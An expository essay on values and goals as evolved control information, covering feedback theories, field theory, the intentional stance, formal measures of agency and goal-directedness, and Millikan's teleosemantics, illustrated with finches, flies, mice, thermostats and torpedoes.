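# Values, Preferences and Standards as Evolved Information Processing, and How to Model Them in Artificial Agents

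## What it means to call a value a piece of information processing

Animals and people want things and rank their options, and people also judge their own conduct. One view treats these wants, rankings and judgements as *control information*, which is information used to select or steer what a system does rather than to describe how things are. On this view, evolution built the mechanisms that produce and use such information, and engineers might build others. George Pugh (1979), in *Values and the Theory of Motivation*, drew the idea from his work designing computerised decision systems. The philosopher Aaron Sloman (1993), in *The mind as a control system*, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (2005), in *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, came to it from artificial intelligence.

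The view has to explain choices such as whether a thirsty bird drinks when a predator is near. The Gouldian finch, a small bird of the northern Australian savannah, visits a waterhole about once a day in the dry season. It drinks with its head down, sucking up water for several seconds at a time, and watches poorly for predators while it does so. Hofmann and Mettke-Hofmann (2025), in *Gouldian Finches (Chloebia gouldiae) Increase the Frequency of Head Movements*, observed the birds at nine waterholes where brown falcons and brown goshawks attacked daily. Suppose that a thirsty finch on a branch can see both the pool and a goshawk. What it sees does not determine whether it flies down, because a finch that had just drunk could see exactly the same scene and stay where it was. The two birds must therefore differ in something other than what they see.

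*A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026) traces much of that difference through a fruit fly's brain, which nobody has done for a finch. The flies had to cross a strip that gave electric shocks to reach yeast. At 75 volts, about 70% of flies that had gone a day without food crossed within the five-minute test, but few fed flies did. Starved flies that could not smell food stayed back like the fed ones. The paper reports that a hunger signal, the peptide leucokinin, makes certain neurons respond more strongly to the smell of food but has no effect on them without the smell. Those neurons reduce the activity of the cells that keep a fly away from shock. Hunger and smell therefore play different roles, and a fly generally needs both to cross.

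### Describing and steering

A thermostat stores two numbers, say 17 for the temperature of the room and 20 for the setting. They may be stored in the same physical form in the same memory, and they differ only in how the rest of the device uses them. When the reading is below the setting, the device heats the room until the reading changes and leaves the setting alone. The reading is descriptive information and the setting is control information. A reading of 17 is wrong if the room is at 25 degrees, but a cold room does not make a setting of 20 wrong.

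Fresco (2013) defines information processing as producing, modifying or removing information, and notes that the information can be factual or instructional. Calling a want a piece of information processing means treating it as instructional information.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume had already argued that beliefs alone don't start any action. A merchant who adds up his accounts learns what sum will pay his debt, but the total would not move him to act if he did not care about paying. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. We use reasoning to find what causes the pleasure or pain, and the impulse then extends to those causes. Hume concluded that reason cannot even resist a passion, because only an impulse can oppose an impulse and reason supplies none: "Reason is, and ought only to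 be the slave of the passions." By the same argument, the belief that a goshawk is near keeps the finch on its branch only if something in the finch already disposes it to avoid goshawks.

Many philosophers think this goes too far. A woman who concludes that she ought to repay a loan often repays it without noticing any urge to do so. Hume replied that some desires, such as kindness to children, are calm. They produce so little emotion that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. Introspection can hardly test this reply, because Hume expects people to notice almost nothing when they introspect. But the reply does give a good reason to identify a want by what it does rather than by how it feels, as the control-information view proposes.

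Modern biology contradicts another of Hume's claims by showing that thirst carries information about the state of the body. Hume held that a passion represents nothing, and that an angry man's anger refers to other things no more than his thirst does. Two papers on fruit flies define thirst differently, and both definitions fit. *Thirst interneurons that promote water seeking and limit feeding behavior in Drosophila* defines it as the neural representation of the internal state that dehydration causes, while *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* defines it as an internal state that drives the animal to seek and drink water. In mice, according to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, neurons in the subfornical organ sense how concentrated the blood is, and stimulating some of them with light immediately triggers drinking. *5. A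 control theory of the mind* bases the whole mind on states that each track a simple property and trigger a response that corrects it. Description and control are therefore distinct functions that a single state can perform. Hume's main point still holds, because a state that only tracked the blood would never make the animal seek water.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, prised the two jobs partly apart in hungry mice. They defined need, N(t), as the food deficit that the animal predicts, and let motivation build up from it once food is within reach:

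M(t) = ∫ [a × N(t) − leak] dt

Here *a* is a scaling factor, and the mouse acts when M passes a threshold. One group of neurons behaved like N, becoming less active as soon as the mouse set off for the food, because a meal was now in prospect. Another group behaved like M and became more active at the same moment. When the experimenters put the food out of reach, the need neurons became more active and the motivation neurons did not change. The samples were small, four to six mice in most tests, and the two groups' functions overlap, since stimulating either group makes mice eat more. Still, the result shows that a brain can register a shortage without yet driving the animal to act on it.

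### From motives to ideals

Everyday words for wants overlap, so they need separate definitions here. A *motive* is a specification inside a system of something to be done, achieved, kept or prevented, whether or not the system acts on it. The finch has at least two motives, to drink and to keep clear of the goshawk, and it still has both after it has flown down. A *goal* is an outcome that gives a system's behaviour its direction, and the obvious candidate here is water in the throat. Philosophers disagree about whether a state counts as a goal because of the pattern of behaviour, the history behind it, or something inside the animal. An agent wants a *terminal goal* for its own sake, as the finch presumably wants the drink, and wants an *instrumental goal*, such as a perch near the water, only as a means.

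A *preference* is a state that represents one option or outcome as worth more to the agent than another. The finch that comes down to drink may have a preference, or it may have two reflexes of which the stronger wins, with nothing in the bird representing the drink as worth the risk. A *value* is a lasting concern that shapes many preferences. Hofmann and Mettke-Hofmann found that the finches moved their heads more often on low perches than up in the trees, more often still on the ground, and most often at the smallest pools. A single lasting concern with predators would explain this, but so would several separate habits.

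A *standard* is a measure an agent uses to judge whether conduct or motives, including its own, are acceptable. An *ideal* is a standard that describes what the agent aspires to be or bring about, and may never fully reach. Nothing in the finches' behaviour suggests that they have standards or ideals.

Suppose a nurse notices at the end of a shift that she gave a patient the wrong dose. She has a motive to say nothing and go home, and another to report the mistake. If she reports it, her goal may be to have the doctor check the patient before midnight. Her preference for a reprimand over leaving the patient at risk comes from a value, a concern for her patients that has shaped many smaller choices. She also holds the standard that nurses should own up to their mistakes, and by it she condemns her wish to keep quiet even though she never acts on it. Her ideal is to be someone who would not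 have felt that wish.

The last two items need extra machinery. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, distinguished a reactive system, which responds as soon as a trigger appears, from a deliberative system, which builds and compares possible plans before acting. He added a third layer that monitors and evaluates the agent's own deliberation. He argued that only an agent with this layer could want, for example, to be an honest and generous person, and he conjectured that many animals deliberate without it. Minsky divided the same range into six levels, from instinctive reactions to self-conscious reflection. Both schemes are conjectures about design, based more on engineering and reflection than on anatomy.

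### Three claims that come apart

People who discuss this view often treat three claims as one. The *origin claim* is that evolution produced wants, preferences and standards. The *job claim* is that a state counts as one of these because of its role in processing information. The *machine claim* is that a machine could therefore have such states too.

Someone can accept the origin claim without accepting the job claim. Evolution also gave the finch red blood, and redness is not a piece of information processing. *Toward a Scientific Axiology of Life* (2008) gives an evolutionary account of values without supplying the job claim. It argues that values began with the first living systems and that the vertebrate mind later turned them into felt ones, but adds that how configurations in the brain came to carry positive or negative meaning "so far defies our comprehension".

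Someone can accept the job claim without accepting evolution. A person who believes that God made the finch can still hold that its thirst is whatever state makes a bird short of water look for some. Engineers, rather than evolution, gave Pugh's computerised systems a component that scored predicted outcomes. Some philosophers, however, hold that a part has a job only if selection kept it for doing that job. On that definition of "job", anyone who accepts the job claim also accepts much of the origin claim.

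Someone who thinks that wanting is just a pattern in behaviour will say that any machine showing the pattern has wants, whatever its inner workings or origin. That person accepts the machine claim by itself. The job claim leads to the machine claim only with the further premise that other materials can do the same work. Sloman called the brain "above all, an information processing control system", but he thought that building a software equivalent of an adult human brain might be possible in theory and impossible in practice, given limits on weight, size, speed and energy. Elżanowski, in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, counts some artefacts among goal-directed systems, but as things that organisms create to achieve their goals.

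Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. For example, knowing the complete evolutionary history of thirst would not settle whether a robot could be thirsty.

### Selection, learning and reward

*Natural selection* occurs wherever individuals differ, pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. Over generations, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, without anyone having to choose them. *Fitness* is expected reproductive success, not actual success, because chance events such as a lightning strike can kill a well-equipped finch before it breeds. In a computer simulation of evolution, fitness is the score used to keep or discard candidates. A trait's *selected effect* is the effect that explains why selection kept the trait. For example, the heart's selected effect is pumping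 blood.

*Learning within a lifetime* changes one individual through its own experience. A finch that escapes a falcon at one pool may avoid that pool afterwards, but its chicks do not inherit this avoidance.

Computer scientists who study learning by trial and error use three further terms. A *reward function* is the rule that gives a learning agent a number for each situation or event, and the agent learns what to do from these numbers. A programmer usually writes it; in an animal, the nearest equivalent is the built-in machinery that makes water pleasant and injury painful. A *value function*, V(s), is the agent's learned estimate of the expected total reward after state s, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, usually with later rewards scaled down. A *policy* is the learned or built-in rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and a reflex is a very simple policy.

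An example with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose a drink is worth 10 to a thirsty finch, a hawk's strike has a value of −100, and the chance of a strike at the pool is one in twenty. Going down to the pool then has a value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, and staying on the branch has a value of 0. A finch whose policy is to pick the higher value goes down. If the finch has just drunk, another drink may be worth only 2. With the same hawk and the same odds, going down has a value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100, or −3.1, so the finch stays on the branch.

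A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent's choices maximise. The agent may actually contain this function, or the function may only describe its choices. Pugh used "value function" to mean the score that a designer builds into a system, which is closer to a reward function than to a learned estimate.

Finches want water because, among their ancestors, those that wanted it left more descendants. Water is thus an *evolved proxy* for fitness, meaning something an organism wants for its own sake because wanting it used to promote fitness. Fitness is easy to confuse with reward, but finches don't track how many grandchildren they have or feel pleasure when the number rises.

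### Genes, culture and experience

Pugh distinguished three sources of what an agent wants, that work at different speeds. Genetic evolution shapes inborn motivation over millions of years, so slowly that this motivation is fixed for any one person or society. Cultural evolution builds up traditions over hundreds or thousands of years. Individual learning can change what a person cares about within a lifetime.

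This last kind of learning changes what a person wants, not only how they get it. In *Attachment and Goals*, Minsky describes a child, Carol, whose mother reproaches her. Because Carol is attached to her mother, the reproach makes her ashamed, and the shame makes her change her goals. If her game had just gone wrong, she would have changed her methods and played somewhere safer next time.

Pugh sorted values into primary ones, which are inborn, and secondary ones, which people derive from experience. The economist Friedrich Hayek objected that this left out the most important source of values, culture. In a lecture recounted on the blog Isegoria, he called innate values and the products of rational thought relatively minor compared with what a society passes on. Bruce Caldwell summarises Hayek's idea of cultural evolution as the evolution of a tradition of learnt rules, norms, ethical precepts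 and practices, such as those to do with property, honesty and contract.

Pugh replied to critics of his scheme that a cultural value becomes one of a person's secondary values once the person adopts it. He also agreed that traditions undergo their own selection, according to how well the cultures that hold them do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to sort values by how they get into a person, as Pugh did, or by what gave them their content, as Hayek did. The nurse's rule about admitting mistakes shows why both matter. She learned it during her training but did not work it out for herself, and it may have spread because hospitals that had it served their patients better.

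In Pugh's account, people inherit genetically feelings such as pride and shame, which make them want the admiration of those around them. This gives them a strong motive to adopt their society's values, and Pugh thought it explained why small children absorb those values so readily.

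## Goals defined by behaviour

Most people who watch a thirsty finch fly down to a pool would say that its goal is water. According to one family of theories, observable behaviour is enough to support this judgement, because a system's behaviour gives it a goal regardless of its history or internal workings. These theories differ over which behaviour counts, and they disagree about whether something as simple as a marble in a bowl has a goal.

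### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it was the source of Wiener's idea that purposeful systems act to close the gap between the present state and a goal.

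In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned the idea into a theory. They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately left out its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, and made it more concrete with the engineering concept of *negative feedback*.

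The thermostat with a reading of 17 and a setting of 20 has all the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor supplies the reading, and the setting is the *reference value*. The device compares the two by subtracting the reading from the reference value to get an error of 3. It then corrects the error by running the heater until the error falls to zero. The feedback is negative because the correction reduces the error. In positive feedback, the output adds to the input, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

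A loop can correct too hard. Suppose that each correction changes the reading by k times the error, so that

new error = (1 − k) × old error

With k at 0.5, an error of 4 shrinks to 2 and then to 1. With k at 2.5, it becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, so the system overshoots its target by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum. When one of these patients lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The patient plainly wants to drink, so a system can have a goal even when a faulty feedback loop stops it from reaching that goal.

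On this theory, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without approaching a final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues also classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for the snake to correct midway. They held that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, so their claims are consistent only if a signal from the frog before the strike is enough to meet that requirement.

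A thermostat stores its reference value as a number, but a system can have a reference value without storing one. A torpedo may hold no record of the ship's position and just steer to keep the angle between its heading and the sound at zero. The theory also doesn't explain why a system has one reference value and not another. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that theories that derive an animal's rewards from the set points of its body leave the origin of those set points to evolution.

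### Persistence, plasticity and fields

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, drawing on Gerd Sommerhoff, described goal-directed behaviour by two properties that many different mechanisms could produce. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, call these properties its signature features. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the tendency to find the path from different starting points. A torpedo turns back towards its target ship after a current drags it off course, and it can hit the ship from many launch points. A finch likewise returns to its path after a gust blows it sideways, and it can find the path from different trees.

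McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, tried to explain how systems come to have these marks. He argued that food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes and people pursuing their goals are all organised in the same way: a smaller thing moves within a larger structure that directs it. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, call the larger structure a *field*. For a torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for a bacterium it is the chemical gradient around its food. Wherever the torpedo strays within the sound, the sound redirects it. Colliding billiard balls also change each other's course, but neither surrounds the other, and Babcock and McShea hold that causes of this kind do not produce persistence or plasticity.

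They distinguish the mechanism of a movement from its guidance. A young sunflower turns to follow the sun through the day. Its genes and growing tissues do the turning, but the direction comes from the light, and in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp the plant stops swinging from east to west. (Sunflowers also have an internal daily rhythm, so the light may not supply quite all of the guidance.)

This theory has trouble explaining why the thirsty finch flies down and the finch that has just drunk does not, because the same field surrounds both birds. A possible answer, from McShea (2016) in *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, is that wants and preferences are themselves large fields within which smaller thoughts and actions move. This is a conjecture, since he concedes that very little is known about such processes, in the brain or otherwise.

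Other critics think that field theory leaves out why a goal matters to the thing that has it. *Living systems are targeted*, a 2025 challenge to the theory, classes it among views that explain the goals of living beings without norms. *A Matter of Time* (2026) instead defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also ground goals in self-maintenance. On these accounts, a bacterium that swims away from food is making a mistake. The drawback is that a homing torpedo has no goal of this kind, however well it steers, because it does nothing to keep itself going.

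### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for goals that relies on predicting behaviour and requires neither a loop nor a field. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of making such predictions. From the *physical stance*, the observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot calculate the currents in its chips, but can predict that it will save its queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its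 behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

Dennett denied that this definition makes goals depend on the observer's ignorance. A being with unlimited computing power could predict every human movement from physics without the intentional stance, but he argued that it would miss a real pattern. For example, a customer can order shares by telephone, by letter or by a nod, and these physical events have almost nothing in common except that each is an order for shares.

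*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting a system's behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that starts its actions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then defines the agency it was meant to be evidence for. Dennett would accept that behaviour defines agency, because he denied that there was anything further for it to be evidence of. The circularity objection persuades only someone who already thinks that two systems could behave alike in every situation while just one of them had goals.

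### Four hard cases

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom if it is flicked, and it ends up there from any starting point on the inner surface. It therefore has persistence and plasticity, but almost nobody thinks it has a goal. Near the bottom, the force on it even has the form of a feedback correction, since it is proportional to the marble's displacement and opposite in direction.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because they allowed purpose only in active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose either. Nagel excluded the marble by requiring that the quantities a system coordinates be able to vary independently. A room can be cold with the furnace on or off, and the thermostat links the two, whereas the marble's position fixes the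 force on it. A critic could object that once the thermostat is wired up, the temperature fixes the state of the furnace too. A fair reply is that cutting the wire would leave a working thermometer and a working furnace, while the marble and the bowl have no such link to cut.

Field theory handles the marble in a bowl worst. The bowl is larger than the marble, surrounds it and directs it, and Babcock and McShea define fields so loosely that they count the wall of a balloon as a field for the gas inside. They can reply that they offer persistence and plasticity as hallmarks of goal-directedness, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, but then they have no reason to deny that the marble is goal-directed. The intentional stance easily excludes the marble, since "it wants to be at the bottom" predicts nothing that elementary physics does not.

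All of these theories attribute a goal to a thermostat, which many people see as an objection to them. Dennett accepted this result and called the thermostat the simplest and least interesting system with goals. He thought a thermostat and a person differ in degree, in how many situations the intentional strategy covers and how much it predicts in them. His answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a thermostat wants nothing.

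Suppose that a crew fires a homing torpedo into an empty sea. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal, and here there are none. On their account the torpedo has no purpose, although the same machine would have one if it were following a ship. The philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. A defender can correctly reply that the torpedo would turn towards a ship if there were one, but the purpose then depends on what the torpedo would do rather than on what it does. Field theorists face the same problem, because without a ship there is no sound field. They could appeal to the crew's intentions, since Babcock and McShea treat a carpenter's intentions as the field that gives a hammer its function. The goal would then belong to the crew and the torpedo together. The intentional stance handles this case best, because an observer who assumes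 that the torpedo is looking for a ship will correctly predict that it circles and listens.

A person can want something and never act on it. The nurse who gave a wrong dose wished to keep quiet, but she reported the mistake. All her behaviour was directed at finding the doctor, and if a colleague had delayed her, she would have gone back to looking for him. By feedback or by Nagel's marks of goal-directedness, reporting was her only goal. A defender of these accounts can call the wish a motive that never became a goal, but must then concede that they leave out some of what people want. On McShea's conjecture, the wish might still direct her thoughts, for instance by making her rehearse excuses. Dennett's observer would look for the wish in her hesitation, and in what she would have done had the patient been in no danger. If it made no difference to anything she might do or say in any circumstances,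 the observer would deny that she had it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

The last two cases depend on what a system *would* do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal definition based on this idea, in which an agent is a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

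Their worked example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts choosing left is an agent under the definition.

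A further experiment distinguishes terminal from instrumental goals. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues disagree with the older theories about the thermostat. They say it is not an agent, because if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, an existing thermostat carries on as before and does not cool a warm room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training of an AI system as an agent, but in general not the policy that training produces, which stays fixed. An animal with only fixed reflexes would be in the same position as the thermostat.

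Under this definition, whether something counts as an agent depends on which variables the model includes, a weakness its proponents acknowledge. Their method also requires someone to label certain variables as *mechanisms*, the rules that determine how other variables respond. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method finds an agent in a model of a mouse and cheese with those labels, but not in essentially the same model without them.

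### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea. They score how goal-directed a system is towards a utility function by how much better than chance the function predicts the system's behaviour.

The calculation starts with a guess about which variables are the system's decisions and which outcomes it cares about. The next step is to work out what an agent with that utility function would do, without assuming that it is always competent. For every level of success, the method takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to build in no further assumptions. With a single decision, this gives the formula

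P(action) = e^(β × utility of the action) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all actions)

The number β measures how closely the agent follows the utility function. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. The method finds the β that best predicts what the system does. The score is the average log probability that the model with this β assigns to the system's actions, minus the average log probability of those actions under random choice.

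For example, suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese, with utility +1, or away from it, with utility −1, and it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best β makes the formula give 0.9 for going towards the cheese, so β is ln 3, or about 1.10. The average log-probability is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. If the mouse chose at random, each action would have a probability of one half, and the average would be −ln 2, or about −0.693. The score is the difference between these averages, ln 2 − 0.325, or about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

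| Share of choices towards the cheese | Best β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin-flipper) | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | ln 2 | 0.19 |
| 90% | ln 3 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −ln 3 | 0.37 |

As the bottom row shows, a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign would distinguish the two. Scores also add up over decisions, so ten separate choices at 90% come to about 3.7 nats. The score therefore measures the amount of evidence and is a poor guide to how strongly the mouse wants the cheese.

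An experiment in a small simulated world supports this. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff. When the goal area was one square, the best policy scored 37.8 for its assigned goal, compared with only 16.8 when the area was three squares. Many more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

The marble shows how far the measure departs from Dennett. If its direction of roll counts as a decision and its height as the outcome, the marble always takes the "favoured" action. By the arithmetic above, it scores the full 0.69 nats for each decision, more than the 90% mouse. Dennett's observer dismissed the marble because physics predicted it just as well, but this measure compares the utility function only with a coin toss. A defender can say that a marble makes no decisions, but the list of decisions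 is a hypothesis that the method does not test. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues does compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a mere device. Kenton and colleagues object that even this method could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, since it considers only what a system actually does.

### Extensions and doubts since 2025

An agent may achieve little because it lacks ability or because it barely tries. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than acting at random. Suppose an agent could build a tower of 10 blocks by fully using its abilities and one of 2 by acting at random. If it builds a tower of 6, it scores 0.5, because 6 is halfway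 between 2 and 10.

The problem of the missing target has returned as well. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) put the mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, and searching looks the same as wandering. They conclude that, by MacDermott and colleagues' definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. That goes too far, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that such an agent scores zero, the bottom of the scale. But the zero is also a problem, because a torpedo that thoroughly searches an empty sea gets the same score as one that drifts. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the goal is absent. An observer could score the torpedo over many launches, most of them with a ship in range, but then whether it has a goal on this launch would depend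 on whether ships were in range on the others.

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and any description can be made slightly more detailed and still fit. They infer that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar view from the mathematics of learning. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for predictive ones, to tell meaningful goals from empty ones.

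Goals are not arbitrary just because they depend on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one too, and physicists measure it without difficulty once they have chosen a frame. For goals, however, there is no agreed way to choose one, as Abel and colleagues say.

Better experiments can narrow the range of possible goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal under strong assumptions: that the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and that the agent chooses perfectly and keeps the same goal in each one. An experimenter studying a finch can set up pools and model hawks, but cannot assume the finch will choose perfectly.

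The alternative is to look for goals inside the agent, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. This is a weak test of what could be found in a brain, because the networks were small and the program examined raw weights. Their example of a mouse that hunts for cheese, aware only that it is looking for something yellow, is harder to dismiss. An experimenter could put a yellow block in one corner and white cheese in another, and the mouse's choice would show which of the two it follows, but not whether yellow was ever the goal of its search.

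## Goals defined by history

A mouse that runs to a yellow block may have been looking for cheese or for something yellow, and watching it run does not show which. In another family of theories, the answer depends on why mice have the machinery for searching. If they have it because searching brought their ancestors food, then food is the goal, even when the mouse ends up at a block. On these theories, a state is a goal because selection kept it, or the machinery that uses it, for a particular outcome.

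### From Wright's formula to proper functions

The philosopher Larry Wright (1973), in *Functions*, asked why pumping blood is a function of the heart and making a thumping sound is not. He proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump. The thump is useful to doctors, but it doesn't explain why animals have hearts. Wright gave a similar formula for behaviour: an animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and the animal does B because of that tendency. A finch that flies to a dried-up pool is therefore still flying for the sake of water, because such flights tend to lead to water. The formula also solves the feedback theory's problem of the torpedo in the empty sea.

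Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to the formula for functions. A hose carrying chlorine springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, but releasing gas is not the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this result by requiring a lineage. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) defines the *proper function* of a type of thing as, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. Nothing copied the leak, so it has no proper function. The blink reflex has the proper function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, although it may fire uselessly many times for each success. A thing need not usually perform its proper function, or even be able to. Millikan argues in an earlier paper, *In Defense of Proper Functions*,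 that theories without history deal badly with things that cannot perform their functions, such as a blind eye.

### How a state gets its goal

Millikan uses functions to distinguish representations that steer, like a thermostat's setting, from those that describe, like its temperature reading. She calls a representation *directive* when its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it to produce the outcome it represents. A *descriptive* representation represents a condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to perform their own functions in the normal way.

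The content of a directive representation thus comes from the systems that use it. When a finch is short of water, it enters an internal state, thirst, and the systems that control its flight and drinking respond to that state. Finches have these systems because, in earlier finches, they responded to the same state by getting water into the body. The state therefore directs them to get water into the body. If an injury made the state put the bird to sleep, the state would still be thirst, but the systems that use it would be malfunctioning.

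Some representations describe and direct at once. Millikan named them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call brings her chicks to her, and they get fed only if there is food there. The call therefore describes where food is and directs the chicks to come and eat. The chicks don't have to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan thinks such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, since an animal must be able to combine beliefs with desires to use either. She suspects that human intentions also work this way. A woman's intention to be in Leeds on Friday can direct her to buy a ticket, and it also describes where she will be, so she can use it to turn down a Friday lunch in London.

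Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. Roughly, any representation has users with a job to do, which it directs, and their success depends on some condition, which it describes. If Artiga is right, Millikan needs another way to distinguish the hen's call from a plain belief.

### The argument, premise by premise

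The case for defining goals by history runs as follows:

1. A system has a goal only if it can fail to reach it, so something must make one outcome the right one.
2. The system's present make-up and behaviour cannot do this, because a broken system follows the laws of physics as exactly as a working one.
3. Past selection can. If machinery exists because it produced G, then G is what it is supposed to produce.
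4. The machinery that uses a given state exists because it produced G when such states guided it.
5. Therefore the goal of that state is G.

Theorists who ground goals in self-maintenance hold that an organism's present make-up can determine its goals. By their standard, an organism that endangers itself is making a mistake, whatever its history. This standard works well for bacteria but poorly for Pacific salmon, which swim upriver, spawn and die. Few people would call that journey a mistake, and selection easily explains it, because the journey is how the salmon reproduce.

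Millikan offers proper function as a theoretical definition. When she moves from "exists because it produced G" to "is supposed to produce G", "supposed to" marks only the difference between working and malfunctioning. She is not deriving an obligation from a fact, though the step can look that way. Her definition is enough to call a heart diseased, but it gives no reason to think that the heart, or the salmon, cares about the outcome.

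### What the frog is after

A frog snaps at small dark things that move. It will swallow lead pellets rolled past it, and it ignores dead flies in front of it. Its goal could be flies, food, or small dark moving things.

A frog's behaviour suggests that its goal is to catch small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's theory the goal is food, because frogs kept snapping over generations due to the nourishment it brought, and eating pellets never helped a frog breed. The goal isn't flies specifically, since beetles fed frogs just as well. Karen Neander also defines content by selection, but disagrees about what the animal perceives. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes her view that a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because responding to such objects is what those states do for the toad. Both views could be right, since a frog can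 perceive small, dark, moving objects while its goal is food.

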